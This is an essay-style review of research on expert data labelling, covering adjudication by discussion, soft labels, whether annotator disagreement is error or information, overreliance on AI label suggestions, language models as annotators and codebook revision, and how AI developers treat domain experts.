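The organisers also compared their counts of dividing cells with those in the patients' original pathology reports. The averages did not differ significantly, but the counts for individual cases matched less closely, with an intraclass correlation of 0.684 (1 would mean identical counts). This correlation is hard to interpret because the original pathologists used a different method and may have used different slides.

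### Settling cases by discussion

Discussion lets experts persuade each other, which a vote does not. One expert can point to something the others missed, but people can also give way to whoever talks most. *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* notes that panels of three experts are common when no independent truth is available, and finds that how they resolve their differences matters. It also mentions earlier worries about vocal leaders and confirmation bias.

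Schaekermann and colleagues designed a procedure to keep the benefits of discussion and limit the social pressure. Their experts classified segments of sleep recordings into five stages: waking, REM sleep and three stages of non-REM sleep. The researchers first recorded 106 minutes of discussion among three sleep technologists at a shared screen, then based their software on what they saw.

- The technologists sometimes joked about one another's grading style, or favoured the views of the most dominant member or the one who seemed most expert. The software therefore hid the experts' identities and backgrounds.
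- Most arguments were about the classification guidelines, so the software asked for reasons tied to particular rules.
- Some disagreements disappeared, without any argument, as soon as somebody changed the display settings. The software let experts adjust the display and recorded the settings behind each label.
- Settling one segment sometimes settled several that came after it. Experts therefore worked through all the disputed cases in a recording, one expert at a time.

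In the main study, 36 experts adjudicated 4,543 cases. Their backgrounds, the quality and presentation of the data, and the guidelines all contributed to disagreement. The same factors also affected, in different ways, whether the group could resolve it. So a team can't assume that the cause of a disagreement will also determine how easily it can be settled.

Adjudication also significantly changed measurements that doctors use to choose a treatment, so the choice of procedure can matter to patients. Nobody could check whether the new measurements were more accurate, because there was no independent record of the true sleep stages. Anonymous experts can still agree on a wrong answer, or give in because they are tired of arguing.

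Meetings of specialists are also hard to arrange. *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy* (Ali, Basham and colleagues, 2019) compared in-person meetings with two remote procedures that let specialists review images at different times. Specialists graded only the severity of the disease in one procedure, and also used a rubric of visible features in the other.

Unlike voting, discussion also produces a record of the experts' reasons. *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment* (2020) tested whether others could learn from such records. Ten non-specialist eye-care professionals saw their own wrong answers on difficult cases, either alone or with the specialists' discussions. Those who saw the discussions understood the reasons for the correct diagnosis significantly better. The experiment was small, but a team could reuse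 such discussions in training at almost no cost.

### A workflow for raising agreement

A team can combine these methods. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a report on a language model from the information company Thomson Reuters, describes a workflow for experts such as lawyers, doctors and financial analysts. The company uses expert labels to check "LLM judges", language models that score the answers of other models. If the experts are inconsistent, the company can't tell whether a judge is any good.

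In this workflow, the team first recruits experts by narrow specialty, since a cardiologist may be unable to label cancer cases well. It then checks its draft guidelines for eight kinds of flaw, including vague definitions, unclear rating scales and missing edge cases. Chen and colleagues cite an analysis that found at least one of these flaws in 77% of guidelines for human evaluation from major language-processing conferences. They suggest having a language model draft the guidelines, a person revise them, and the model then search the revised version for flaws.

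Next, the experts do a calibration round. They separately label a varied batch with many difficult cases, then discuss their differences, and the team updates the guidelines before the experts label the full set. Once they have labeled it, the team calculates agreement, returns only the disputed records for discussion, and passes any deadlock between two annotators to a neutral expert chosen in advance. The settled labels become the gold standard.

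The order of the steps matters. If experts talked before labelling, their answers would no longer be independent, and their agreement score would be a poor measure of the guidelines. The team must also calculate the score before the final discussion, because agreement afterwards will be close to 100% almost by definition. Returning only the disputed records saves a lot of time but leaves shared mistakes uncorrected, as in the dividing-cell example. A team could catch some of them by also sending back a random sample of the records on which everyone agreed.

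Chen and colleagues recommend the workflow because it has worked for them. They do not report an experiment comparing it with a simpler one, so it isn't clear which steps are worth the experts' time.

### Keeping all the labels

A team can also keep the disagreement in its training data instead of choosing one label. If three of five annotators say that a message is offensive, the team can train its model to predict 0.6, which is called a soft label. Or it can include the message five times, labeled "offensive" three times and "not offensive" twice. With standard training methods, the two approaches are nearly equivalent if every record has the same number of labels. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) describes a large comparison in which both of these simple approaches beat more complex ones.

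Testing has to change as well. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) describes contests that compare the model's predicted shares with the annotators' actual shares, for instance by adding up the differences. If the annotators split 60 to 40 and the model predicts 90 to 10, the difference is 0.3 for each label, or 0.6 in total. The same prediction would get full marks if only the majority label were scored.

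Keeping individual graders' labels can be worthwhile even for a team that believes in a single right answer. Schaekermann and colleagues cite work on diabetic eye disease in which researchers trained models to imitate individual graders and then combined them. The combination outperformed a single model trained on majority labels when both were tested against an adjudicated standard. A majority vote discards information about which graders tend to be strict or lenient, and this information seems to have helped.

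A clinic that receives a prediction of 60% must still decide whether to call the patient in. Keeping all the labels lets the team postpone choosing a cut-off for that decision, possibly until the choice reaches people who know how much harm a missed case or a false alarm would do.

### Error or information?

The choice of method reflects a dispute about what disagreement means. On one view, each record has a correct label and disagreement is error. The classic method based on this view is the Dawid–Skene model of 1979. It starts from provisional labels, such as the majority's, and estimates each annotator's error rates by comparing their answers with these labels. It then recalculates the labels, giving more weight to reliable annotators, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing. This produces one best estimate of each record's correct label.

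The other view is that disagreement carries information about the records, the labels or the annotators. *What Majority Labels Hide* traces this position through a series of language studies. One study found that people still disagreed about whether one sentence follows from another as researchers collected more ratings. If the disagreement came only from random mistakes about clear cases, more ratings should reveal one dominant answer. "Perspectivist" researchers go further and want to preserve differences of opinion in training and testing, even outside the most subjective tasks.

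*Whose Ground Truth?* (Denton, Díaz and colleagues, 2021) argues that who the annotators are can affect the labels, and that lived experience can count as expertise. It notes that among people who have experienced online abuse, women are more likely than men to identify it as abuse. It also cites a study of Twitter posts by gang-involved young people in Chicago, which compared graduate students with annotators who knew the local language and events. The students consistently underestimated aggression, according to *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026). A majority vote among mostly student annotators would have reproduced that mistake.

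Denton and colleagues observe that such experience does not always follow demographic lines. In one of their examples, labels from feminist and antiracist activists improved models of hate speech. Denton and colleagues advise teams to look for systematic differences between groups of annotators and to consider releasing each annotator's labels alongside the combined ones. They also allow that a team may have good reasons to keep personal judgement out, for instance if the labels are meant to apply a platform's written policy.

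Munir and colleagues make the broadest case for treating disagreement as information. They searched 30,897 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and reviewed 346 of them. They criticize what they call the "noisy sensor" fallacy, which treats annotators as faulty instruments and their differences as errors. They argue that majority votes silence minorities on questions such as whether a message is toxic, and that teams score higher on agreement measures like Fleiss' kappa when they suppress real differences. In one study they reviewed, developers could choose the demographic make-up of a "jury" of annotators, and changing the jury changed 14% of the toxicity classifications.

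Munir and colleagues cite research on simplified texts for people with intellectual disabilities, in which academic and clinical experts often overestimated how much the readers would understand. Those experts could have agreed perfectly with one another and still been wrong about the readers' comprehension.

The review is better evidence that these problems occur than that they are typical. Of its 346 papers, 256 (74%) came from CHI, CSCW and FAccT, which are conferences on human-computer interaction and fairness. Another 18 came from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, whose papers were filtered more strictly. Many of the strongest examples concern hate speech, toxicity and safety, where people's values differ, so they are a weaker guide to tasks such as judging whether a cell is dividing.

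### The case for plain mistakes

Some disagreement comes from error rather than from differing views of the disease or ambiguity in the scan. Examples include the annotator who marked almost every image as healthy, and a doctor who misreads a question or clicks the wrong button at the end of a shift. If a team keeps all of these labels, it trains its model on the mistakes.

Critics of a single ground truth sometimes rely on correct answers themselves. Munir and colleagues cite a finding that people with direct lived experience were 1.9 times as accurate as paid crowdworkers on material from their own domain. Calculating that figure requires deciding which answers were right, so the finding supports choosing different annotators but not giving up the idea of a correct label.

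The two sides are often talking about different tasks. A tumour is either malignant or not, whatever the panel thinks, and the patient's later health may show which, but whether a joke is offensive may depend on who hears it. Many expert labels fall between these cases. Glaucoma is a real disease, but somebody chose the cut-offs in a four-level scale of glaucoma risk, and two competent doctors can place them differently. A team can reduce this disagreement by fixing the cut-offs, but it should not then say that a doctor who preferred a different one made an error.

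### Separating the sources statistically

If disagreement mixes mistakes with different interpretations, it would help to know how much there is of each. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, adapt a method from psychological testing and survey research. They give each labelling decision a hidden score, which determines how likely the annotator is to choose the correct label:

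score = μ + β + ρ + σ

Here μ is the record's true label. The term β is the record's difficulty, which affects every annotator, as with a blurred image or the sentence "There is a bird in a cage that can talk". The term ρ is a lasting tendency of the individual annotator, caused for example by a lack of training, and σ covers passing influences such as tiredness. A formula then converts the score into a probability.

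This version assumes one truth for all annotators. To allow for several, the researchers replace μ with μ + δ, where δ is the lasting difference between one annotator's interpretation of a record and the shared one. An annotator can then differ from the others and still be right by their own standard, or make mistakes by that standard.

Separating genuine disagreement from error requires knowing what each annotator meant. Chew and colleagues used a dataset called VariErr, in which four annotators read 500 pairs of sentences, decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and explained each label. Two months later, the same people judged all the labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them. If an annotator rejected their own earlier label, the researchers counted it as a mistake by that person's own standard.

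The researchers then defined error in two ways. When an error meant a departure from the consensus, records varied more than annotators did, with standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on the model's scale. Ambiguous records had about nine times the odds of an error, but that figure is partly circular because the researchers identified the ambiguous records from the pattern of annotations.

When an error was defined as a label that the annotator later rejected, the result reversed, and errors varied much more between annotators (standard deviation 1.19) than between records (0.05). In the model, a typical annotator rejected about 7% of their own labels, and most annotators would fall between roughly 2% and 21%. So annotators do make plain mistakes, and some make many more than others. They were less likely to reject their labels on ambiguous records, where they disagreed with their colleagues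 but mostly stood by their own answers.

In a third analysis, Chew and colleagues examined what determined whether one annotator accepted another's label. An annotator typically had about a 90% chance of accepting it. Of the variation that the model assigned to a source, about 49% came from how strict the annotator judging the label was, 40% from the record, 10% from the particular pair of annotators and 1% from the annotator who supplied the label. The researchers conclude that several individual truths describe this task better than one shared truth.

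The third analysis supports that conclusion less strongly than the paper suggests. By the paper's own description, a task with individual truths should show much more variation between labellers and between pairs than between records, but this one showed much less. Most of the evidence for individual truths comes from the judges' strictness, and a strict judge may have high standards without having a different interpretation. In four of the 16 pairs, people judged their own labels, so part of the pair effect may come from annotators recognising their own reasoning. A mixture of shared difficulty and personal differences seems a more natural explanation. With only four annotators, all the estimates of how much people differ are very uncertain.

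Chew and colleagues warn that patterns of agreement between pairs of annotators do not prove that several answers are valid. Two annotators may agree because they use the same shortcut, or because both are specialists and the others are novices. In the second case, a team that kept every label to preserve diversity would also keep the novices' errors.

The method still helps a team choose how to settle disagreement. If most of the variation comes from the records, clearer instructions and more discussion of hard cases are likely to help. If it comes from the annotators, the team should find out whether they differ in skill or in interpretation before deciding whose labels to combine. A simpler analysis, which only separates variation due to records from variation due to annotators, works on any dataset with several labels per record. To investigate what this analysis leaves out, a team can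 ask its experts to explain their labels and to relabel some records a few weeks later.

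## Labelling with suggestions from AI

Rewriting guidelines, discussing hard cases and relabelling take experts' time. A team can save some of this time by having a model label each record first, so the expert only has to check the label. This works well if the expert catches most of the model's mistakes. Researchers call it overreliance when an annotator accepts a suggestion they should have rejected.

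### How the tools work

IBM researchers built several of these tools in the early 2020s, and some of them had also interviewed labelling teams about their ground truth. *AI Assisted Data Labeling with Interactive Auto Label* (Desmond, Brachman and colleagues, 2022) describes one that works roughly like this.

1. The tool picks a small, representative sample of records, and the annotator labels them.
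2. A model learns from these labels. It is "semi-supervised", which means that it also learns from the unlabelled records, typically by assuming that similar records have the same label.
3. The tool shows the next record with a predicted label, and the annotator accepts it or chooses another.
4. The model updates itself from the annotator's decisions. The tool also uses active learning, which usually means asking about the records on which the model is least certain, because those answers teach it the most.
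5. The tool reports how good its suggestions have been. The annotator can then review similar records as a group and apply one label to all of them.

In the last step, called batching, the tool might find 40 customer messages that seem to ask where a parcel is and display them together under "delivery". Reading them might take 10 seconds each, or nearly 7 minutes in all, whereas confirming the batch takes one click. But most of the saving comes from not reading every message closely, so a refund request among the 40 may well get the wrong label.

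In *AI Assisted Data Labeling*, an IBM demonstration from 2020, the annotator works with an assistant until it seems ready for automation, then hands over the remaining records. In *Semi-Automated Data Labeling*, Desmond, Duesterwald and colleagues (2021) track how often the annotator and the model agree, and report the figure at checkpoints. Agreement is a good sign of readiness if the annotator decides before seeing the model's suggestion. Otherwise, some of the agreement may come from the annotator going along with the suggestion.

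### Two IBM experiments from 2021

*Increasing the Speed and Accuracy of Data Labeling Through an AI Assisted Interface* (Desmond, Muller and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of AI suggestions with 54 Mechanical Turk workers, who were not domain experts. The workers chose from 21 labels. The interface recommended one label and showed a short list of the most probable ones. The researchers compared suggestions from two models against no assistance. They kept the suggestions fixed during the study, so the experiment did not test the updating in step 4.

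| | No suggestions | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions that were right | – | 44% | 59% |
| Workers' accuracy | 72% | 79% | 78% |
| Seconds per record | 9.36 | 8.81 | 9.07 |
| Wrong suggestions that workers accepted | – | 11% | 26% |

The workers did better with suggestions than without, even though both models were less accurate than the unaided workers. The gain from the stronger model was not statistically significant. The short list probably explains much of the improvement, since choosing among a few likely labels is easier than searching through 21. The weaker model saved more time than the stronger one, but even it would save the workers only about 9 minutes per 1,000 records.

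Surprisingly, the stronger model did not lead to better labels. Out of every 100 records, the weaker model got 56 wrong, and workers accepted about 6 of those mistakes. The stronger model got only 41 wrong, but workers accepted about 11 of them. With 54 workers, the difference could be due to chance, but it is also what we would expect if people check less carefully when a tool is usually right.

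The other experiment, *AI-Assisted Human Labeling* (2021), by Ashktorab and colleagues at IBM, tested batching with 156 Mechanical Turk workers. The researchers compared labelling a batch in one action with labelling records individually, measuring accuracy and time. They also looked for ways to reduce overreliance on the AI and examined how the AI's quality affected it.

A year later, *Reliance and Automation for Human-AI Collaborative Data Labeling Conflict Resolution* (2022) applied batches to adjudication, in which workers settle records that earlier annotators disagreed on. The 144 workers in the study could resolve whole groups of conflicts automatically, and this automation raised their accuracy per unit of time. That measure can rise even when accuracy falls, because someone who gets 80% right in 8 minutes scores higher than someone who gets 90% right in 10. The study also found that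 showing workers both the annotators' labels and the AI's choice may reduce inappropriate reliance on automation.

These experiments are now mainly of historical interest as tests of AI, since few teams today would use a model that is right 59% of the time. But people still have to decide how closely to check a suggestion, and it is more tempting to skip careful checking when the model is more accurate.

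### How faster work can produce worse labels

Suppose an expert has to label 1,000 records. Working alone, the expert makes 50 errors. A model gets 100 of the records wrong. When the expert works from the model's suggestions, they accept 70 of the 100 wrong ones. For the table, we assume that 20 of the expert's own 50 errors fall on records the model gets wrong, because records that are hard for a model are often hard for people too.

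| | Errors on the 900 records the model gets right | Errors on the 100 it gets wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Expert alone | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Expert with suggestions | 0 | 70 | 70 |

The suggestions prevent 30 errors and cause 50 new ones. If the expert needs 30 seconds per record alone and 12 seconds with suggestions, the suggestions cut the work from 8.3 hours to 3.3. A manager would see that the job went much faster and that the expert corrected 30 of the model's mistakes. The team would have to label a sample without suggestions to find out that the expert would have made fewer errors alone.

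Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, define the two rates that matter most here. Undercorrection is the share of wrong suggestions that the annotator accepts (70% in the example). Overcorrection is the share of right suggestions that the annotator rejects (0% in the example). If annotators always find the right label after rejecting a wrong one, then:

error rate = (1 − model accuracy) × undercorrection + model accuracy × overcorrection

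In the example this gives 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0 = 7%, compared with 5% for the expert alone. The tool would improve the labels only if the expert accepted fewer than 50 of the 100 wrong suggestions. If the expert also wrongly changed 2% of the right suggestions, that would add 18 errors, and they could then accept no more than 31 of the wrong ones.

Model accuracy matters just as much. If the model got 950 records right and the expert still accepted 70% of its mistakes, there would be 35 errors, fewer than the expert makes alone. Even if the expert accepted every suggestion, there would be only 50 errors. The riskiest model is therefore one that is less accurate than the expert but good enough that the expert stops checking its suggestions.

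The 70 errors are also worse than 70 random ones because they all come from the same model, so they probably follow a pattern that the next model can learn. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research which found that errors were more systematic when people corrected automatic labels than when they labelled from scratch. If the team used these labels as test data, the original model would match 970 of them and score 97%, although it is right only 90% of the time.

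### Which mistakes people miss

Beck and colleagues measured these rates with 2,784 workers from Prolific, an online platform. The workers had to find greenhouse gas emissions in tables from company reports. Each worker saw ten tables, each with a value described as correct "according to the AI", and judged whether it was right. The researchers had chosen the values, including the wrong ones. They scored workers on the last seven tables, four of which had wrong values.

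Workers caught 82% of spelling errors, such as confused digits, and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. But they caught only 31% of values that broke the rules about what to count, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. Their undercorrection rate for these errors was 69%, almost the same as in the invented example. In another table the suggested value was right, but workers had to know about two ways of reporting emissions from purchased electricity to see this. Only 21% of them judged it correctly.

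An accountant who knew the reporting rules would surely have done better. But experts might similarly miss mistakes that fall outside their specialty, or that they can't spot from the information on the screen. The experiment didn't measure how often this happens.

The researchers also varied the working conditions. Some workers had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a suggested one, and they rejected fewer values as a result. Overall accuracy did not fall, though Beck and colleagues treat the drop in rejections as a warning about extra effort. Workers who had to enter corrections were right 68% of the time and the others 66%, a difference that disappeared in a statistical model that accounted for workers' characteristics. The extra effort made workers miss more errors, but it also kept them from changing values that were already right. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate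 tenth of workers had no clear effect, and it did not matter whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong.

Workers who were sceptical of AI did better than enthusiasts because they let fewer errors through. This is not enough reason for teams to hire sceptics, because only 1,230 of the workers had completed the survey about their attitudes, and the sceptics may have differed in other ways too. Doubt was also an advantage in this test because 57% of the scored suggestions were wrong. Rejecting every value would therefore have scored 57%, compared with 43% for accepting every value. Habitual doubt would be much less useful with a model that is right 95% of the time.

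### Suggestions on matters of judgement

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, studied a task with several plausible answers, unlike the emissions tables, which had known answers. They asked 410 crowdworkers to mark the themes in quotes from community conversations, such as vaccine hesitancy in New York or housing in Boston. Some workers saw no suggestions, some saw a list of labels from a language model (GPT-4 or Llama 3.1), and some found GPT-4's labels already highlighted on the form.

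The suggestions didn't save time. On the New York quotes, annotators took an average of 54 seconds without suggestions and between 66 and 91 seconds with them. Some of the difference may come from an extra question that asked them to rate the suggestions. In most conditions, annotators with suggestions also felt more confident and believed they understood the task better, but they did no better on simple questions that tested their understanding.

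Their labels did move strongly towards the model's. The model scored significantly higher when the researchers used these annotators' majority votes as the ground truth than when they used labels from people who had worked alone. The score rose for the same reason as it rose from 90% to 97% in the invented example, but here nobody can say which set of labels is right. The suggestions may have reminded people of themes they had overlooked, since the New York scheme had 20 detailed labels. Even so, the assisted labels are poor evidence of whether the model labels the quotes as people do. Anyone testing that should collect labels without suggestions.

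Agreement scores do not show the problem either. Beck and colleagues point out that annotators who see the same suggestions can agree because the suggestions influenced all of them. In that case, kappa rises even if the labels get worse.

### Asking people to think first

If people rely on the first answer they see, one remedy is to make them reason before they accept it. Designers call such methods cognitive forcing functions. One kind asks people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation, and another delays the recommendation. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier research in which these methods reduced overreliance more than explanations of the AI's advice did, but users gave the most effective methods the lowest ratings.

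Ashktorab and colleagues tried the idea on a newer kind of annotation, in which people edit text instead of choosing labels. A company wanted to train a language model to answer employees' questions about benefits and other personnel matters. The annotator asked a question, the model drafted an answer from a company document, and the annotator corrected the draft for use as a training example. Thirty-four people did eight tasks each. Some drafts contained hallucinations, which are statements that the document did not support.

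Hallucinations significantly lowered the quality of the final text. The forcing functions improved quality overall but did not significantly reduce the damage from hallucinations. Some people who already had a correct answer added the model's text to the end of it, even when the two contradicted each other. An annotator choosing one label from a list can't combine two answers this way. With text, an independent first answer helps only if the annotator then compares it with the model's draft and deletes whatever is wrong.

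### Language models as annotators

Many projects now let a language model do most of the labelling, while experts write the rules and check some of the results. *Enhancing human annotation* reports that older GPT models classified 180 search tasks by how much thinking they required, and agreed with experts as much as the experts agreed with each other. This suggests a model could replace one expert on a panel for this task, although it is weaker evidence if the experts often disagree.

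Tavakoli and Zamani (2025), in *Reliable Annotations with Less Effort*, found that AI models' labels were often inconsistent and changed with the wording of the prompt, and that the models' stated confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. They sent people only the cases where a model had low confidence or several models disagreed, which made the labels more reliable and cut human effort by up to 45%.

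He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, used disagreement more ambitiously, to repair the labelling scheme itself. Their project labels what tutors do in mathematics lessons, with 29 kinds of tutoring move and a "none" option. Two education experts wrote an initial scheme, or codebook, and then spent six months improving it in weekly meetings. Separately, the researchers gave the initial codebook to six language models from different companies, which used it to label 6,595 remarks by tutors. They scored the disagreement on each remark as follows:

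D = −Σ p log₂ p / log₂ n

p is the share of models that chose a given label, the sum runs over all the labels chosen, and n is the number of models. D is 0 if all six models agree and 1 if each chooses a different label. It is about 0.39 if they split evenly between two labels, and 0.61 if they split evenly among three.

The researchers then tried three ways of using the experts' time on disputed cases. They judged each codebook by having the six models apply it to 4,032 other remarks whose labels the experts had already agreed on.

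| Who revised the codebook, and how | Time per expert | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (initial codebook) | – | 53.4% |
| A language model alone | None | 53.1% |
| Experts edited the model's proposed changes | 0.9 hours | 53.7% at best |
| Experts answered the model's questions | 3.0 hours | 60.5% at best |
| Experts labelled and explained disputed remarks | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |
| Experts alone, in weekly meetings | Six months | 57.8% |

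The language model did not help on its own because it had access to the models' disagreements but not to the experts' preferences. In the most successful method, each expert labelled 60 disputed remarks without seeing the models' answers and gave a reason for every choice. A language model then used the 120 labels and explanations to rewrite the codebook.

He and colleagues show that a few hours of well-aimed expert work can greatly improve a rough scheme for use by language models, but they don't test whether human annotators would find the new codebook better. Their conclusion that this method can shorten months of revision to days is too generous. The experts who supplied those 2.8 hours had learned the task over a long project, and a newcomer's explanations might have been much less useful. The experts also used this method after the other two. They never revised a label once they had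 agreed on it, so their six-month codebook was scored partly against labels chosen under older versions of the rules.

Even with the best codebook, 35% of the models' labels differed from the experts'. The six annotating models dated from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. Some of the gap also comes from the task, because the experts had accepted more than one label for 6.1% of the remarks and the researchers counted only the first label.

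Different models can make the same mistake, just as different experts can, so a team that uses this method should still have its experts check a random sample of the records on which the models agree.

### What experts still do, and who controls the scheme

In a project like this, experts write the first scheme, decide disputed cases, explain their decisions and label the test set. They handle far fewer records, but the records are harder. The tutoring experts spent almost three minutes on each disputed remark. Teams that budget expert time per record will therefore underestimate the cost.

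It is less clear who controls the scheme. The tutoring experts had the most formal authority when they edited the model's draft, since they could accept, reject or rewrite every change they reviewed. Yet this editing barely improved the codebook. They spent less time on it, but they may also have accepted plausible wording they would not have written themselves, much as annotators accept plausible labels.

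The experts had more influence on the result when they labelled and explained remarks instead, but a language model turned their explanations into general rules for 24 labels. For example, an expert might explain that "Good, so what comes next?" is a prompt rather than praise, and mean only that remark. The model might then write a rule that praise followed by a question never counts as praise. Unless the experts read and approve the new rules, the model determines how widely each of their judgements applies.

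Choosing which cases experts see is also a form of control. Experts who see only disputed records can comment only on the problems in those records. In the chest X-ray project, radiologists from an East African country pointed out conditions that the scheme had left out. Six models working from that scheme might all have labelled an image showing one of those conditions "normal", and no expert would then have seen it. Experts need a way to look at unflagged records and propose labels that the scheme lacks.

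Revising a codebook has the advantage of producing ordinary text, so an expert can read a rule, object to it and have it changed. This is much harder with the older IBM tools, in which a model learned each label from the annotator's clicks.

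## How AI developers treat domain experts

Experts can correct a labelling scheme only if developers show it to them while there is still time to change it, and take their objections seriously. *What Makes An Expert?* cites research that found machine learning work devalued experts' knowledge even though developers sought it out as specialised and critical. In the 112 publications it reviewed, researchers mostly used experts for textbook knowledge, which a person can memorise and reproduce, for example by labelling data.

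This habit goes back to the "expert systems" of earlier decades, programs that imitated a specialist's reasoning with stored facts and rules. Diana Forsythe observed and interviewed their builders. *What Makes An Expert?* recounts from her 1993 work that the builders treated knowledge as a set of universal rules, so they often consulted only one expert or a handful.

### Experts as data collectors

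Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan (2022), in *The Deskilling of Domain Expertise in AI Development*, interviewed 68 developers building AI for places with few resources. The projects depended on experts such as farmers and radiologists to create datasets. The developers saw these experts as data collectors and gave them standardised, repeatable tasks. When the data was poor, developers blamed the experts' work habits, described the experts as corrupt, lazy or non-compliant, and tried to improve the data by disciplining them.

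Deskilling means reorganising skilled work so that it needs little skill. For example, a project might ask a farmer who can tell from the soil, the weather and the look of a field why a crop is failing to photograph 50 leaves a day from a fixed distance and label each one "healthy" or "diseased". The farmer may know that the local disease starts in the roots, so many plants with healthy leaves are already dying, but the task gives them no way to record this. If they label a healthy leaf from a dying plant "diseased", the developers will probably see a careless mistake.

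The interviewees were developers, so the study is good evidence of how developers think about experts, but it can't show how often their accusations were fair. It also doesn't show that anyone lost a skill. The farmer in the example still knows how to farm, even though the job on the project has become simple. Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan want developers to treat experts as full technical partners who help create both datasets and models.

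### Data cascades

An earlier study, *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021), shows that leaving experts out can cause "data cascades". These are problems with data that compound and cause damage later, often after the system is in use. Between May and July 2020, the researchers interviewed 53 AI practitioners who worked in areas where mistakes can hurt people or other living things, such as cancer detection and wildlife conservation. Of these, 92% had experienced at least one cascade, and 45% had experienced two or more in a project. The table gives the number who reported each cause.

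| Cause of the cascade | All (53) | India (23) | East and West Africa (14) | US (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The physical world differed from the training data | 29 | 13 | 6 | 10 |
| Developers lacked knowledge of the field | 23 | 11 | 8 | 4 |
| Developers and their partners had conflicting incentives | 17 | 7 | 8 | 2 |
| Organisations documented data poorly | 11 | 4 | 5 | 2 |

Developers in the study mostly turned to domain experts only when a model wasn't working as intended. One team in India built a model to predict where poachers would strike. After the team deployed it, wildlife patrollers objected that the predicted places were wrong. The developers worked with the patrollers and learned that most poaching attacks were missing from the data. Patrols that follow a model trained on such data can end up in a few well-documented places, leaving others open to poachers. Testing the model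 on more of the same data would not have revealed the problem, but the patrollers could probably have pointed it out before training.

The second and third causes were much more common outside the US. American practitioners could often start from existing sources such as satellite data, but most of the others had to collect data from scratch with local partners, so they depended more on experts and had more opportunities to mishandle the relationship. The groups are too small for precise comparisons. The 92% figure is also a poor estimate of how often AI projects in general have this trouble, because it comes from people's own accounts in interviews that asked specifically about data quality.

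### Why experts supply poor data

Some complaints about experts are true. A developer in wildlife conservation told Sambasivan and colleagues that people in the field often forgot to reset a GPS app, which then recorded their position every hour instead of every five minutes. Another team found that 25–30% of doctors' recordings lasted less than ten minutes and were useless for its analysis. In a few projects, field workers made up data.

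In one project, the doctors did not want to run long tests, and the team had to explain why the length mattered. Nurses, patrollers and farmers often did data work on top of their ordinary jobs without adequate pay. One health worker in India had stopped making an effort because the salary was 3,000 rupees a month whether the data were good or bad. Managers at partner organisations could gain joint publications and media attention from a project, while the frontline workers who collected the data did not.

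Discipline does little to fix most of these problems. It might help someone remember the GPS setting, but it doesn't give a nurse more time. High payments didn't always work either, since they sometimes led people to collect too much of one kind of data. One practitioner got better results by showing field partners the quality of their data as they entered it, so they could correct mistakes immediately.

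Many developers also had no training in collecting data, because their courses had used clean, ready-made datasets. Their field rewards new models far more than careful data work, so a developer has good reason to want the data finished quickly and may find it easier to blame the nurse than to redesign the task.

### Experts who changed the question

Experts have much more influence in some scientific projects. *How Data Scientists Work Together With Domain Experts in Scientific Collaborations* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2019) draws on interviews with 16 data scientists and 6 biomedical scientists in the US about 26 projects. It classifies 22 of the projects as setting out to answer a given question. In 13 of these, the team later moved on to looking for a better question.

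One team began by asking what opioid addiction is, then turned to overdose, abuse and dependence. A data scientist on the team explained that the choice depended on "the ground truth we actually have from the data". Such a change affects the labels, because a patient who once took too much morphine by accident belongs under "overdose" but may never have been dependent on it. Another team first asked what stress is and ended up monitoring stress related to disease, which a biomedical scientist called "a much better question".

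The biomedical scientists had advantages that the farmers and nurses lacked. In the usual workflow, they supplied the dataset and asked the first research question. Four of the six interviewed also managed projects. Their influence probably came as much from this position as from their knowledge, since a patroller may know as much about poaching as they do about biomedicine but has no authority over the team.

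Data scientists still had considerable power when they translated a medical question into one that a computer could answer. They preferred prediction because it has mature algorithms and a clear score. A biomedical scientist who studied whether cancer patients take their medication was more interested in "what intervention can be done". A model may accurately predict which patients will stop taking a drug without showing what would help them continue. The scientist often wondered how else the question could be translated, and found the process hard to follow.

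Changing the question makes work harder for developers too. In a project on sepsis, the data scientists were predicting how long patients would survive when their medical colleagues raised new questions about the types and stages of the disease. One of the data scientists said, "We were lost in which model to build."

Mao and colleagues argue that science benefits when a team's shared understanding of its question keeps breaking down, as long as members increasingly agree on how to work together. This is plausible, but the study did not measure whether projects that changed their question produced better science. The researchers found some interviewees through their own networks, and people may prefer the question they ended up with.

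### Collecting reasons as well as labels

Developers learn little of what an expert knows from labels alone. In *Facilitating Knowledge Sharing from Domain Experts to Data Scientists*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2021) first asked four data scientists how they learned about an unfamiliar field. One had watched experts label data line by line. Another, on a legal project, had asked experts to change a text as little as possible until its label no longer applied, which showed which words the label depended on.

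Park and colleagues turned these practices into a tool called Ziva. It groups similar texts and picks a typical one from each group, so that a few examples cover most of the field. The expert sorts these examples into topics and descriptions, such as "food" and "tasty", then justifies each text's label. The researchers compared five ways of justifying labels, using restaurant reviews. Twelve people tried the methods in a lab study, and seven data scientists ranked the results by usefulness, with five points for first place and one for last.

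| How people justified a label | Seconds per review | Points from data scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted the important words | 39 | 12.5 |
| Shortened the review to the essential part | 107 | 17.5 |
| Edited the review until the label no longer fitted | 107 | 22.5 |
| Highlighted words under each topic and description | 37 | 22.5 |
| Marked the words for topic and description separately | 82 | 30 |

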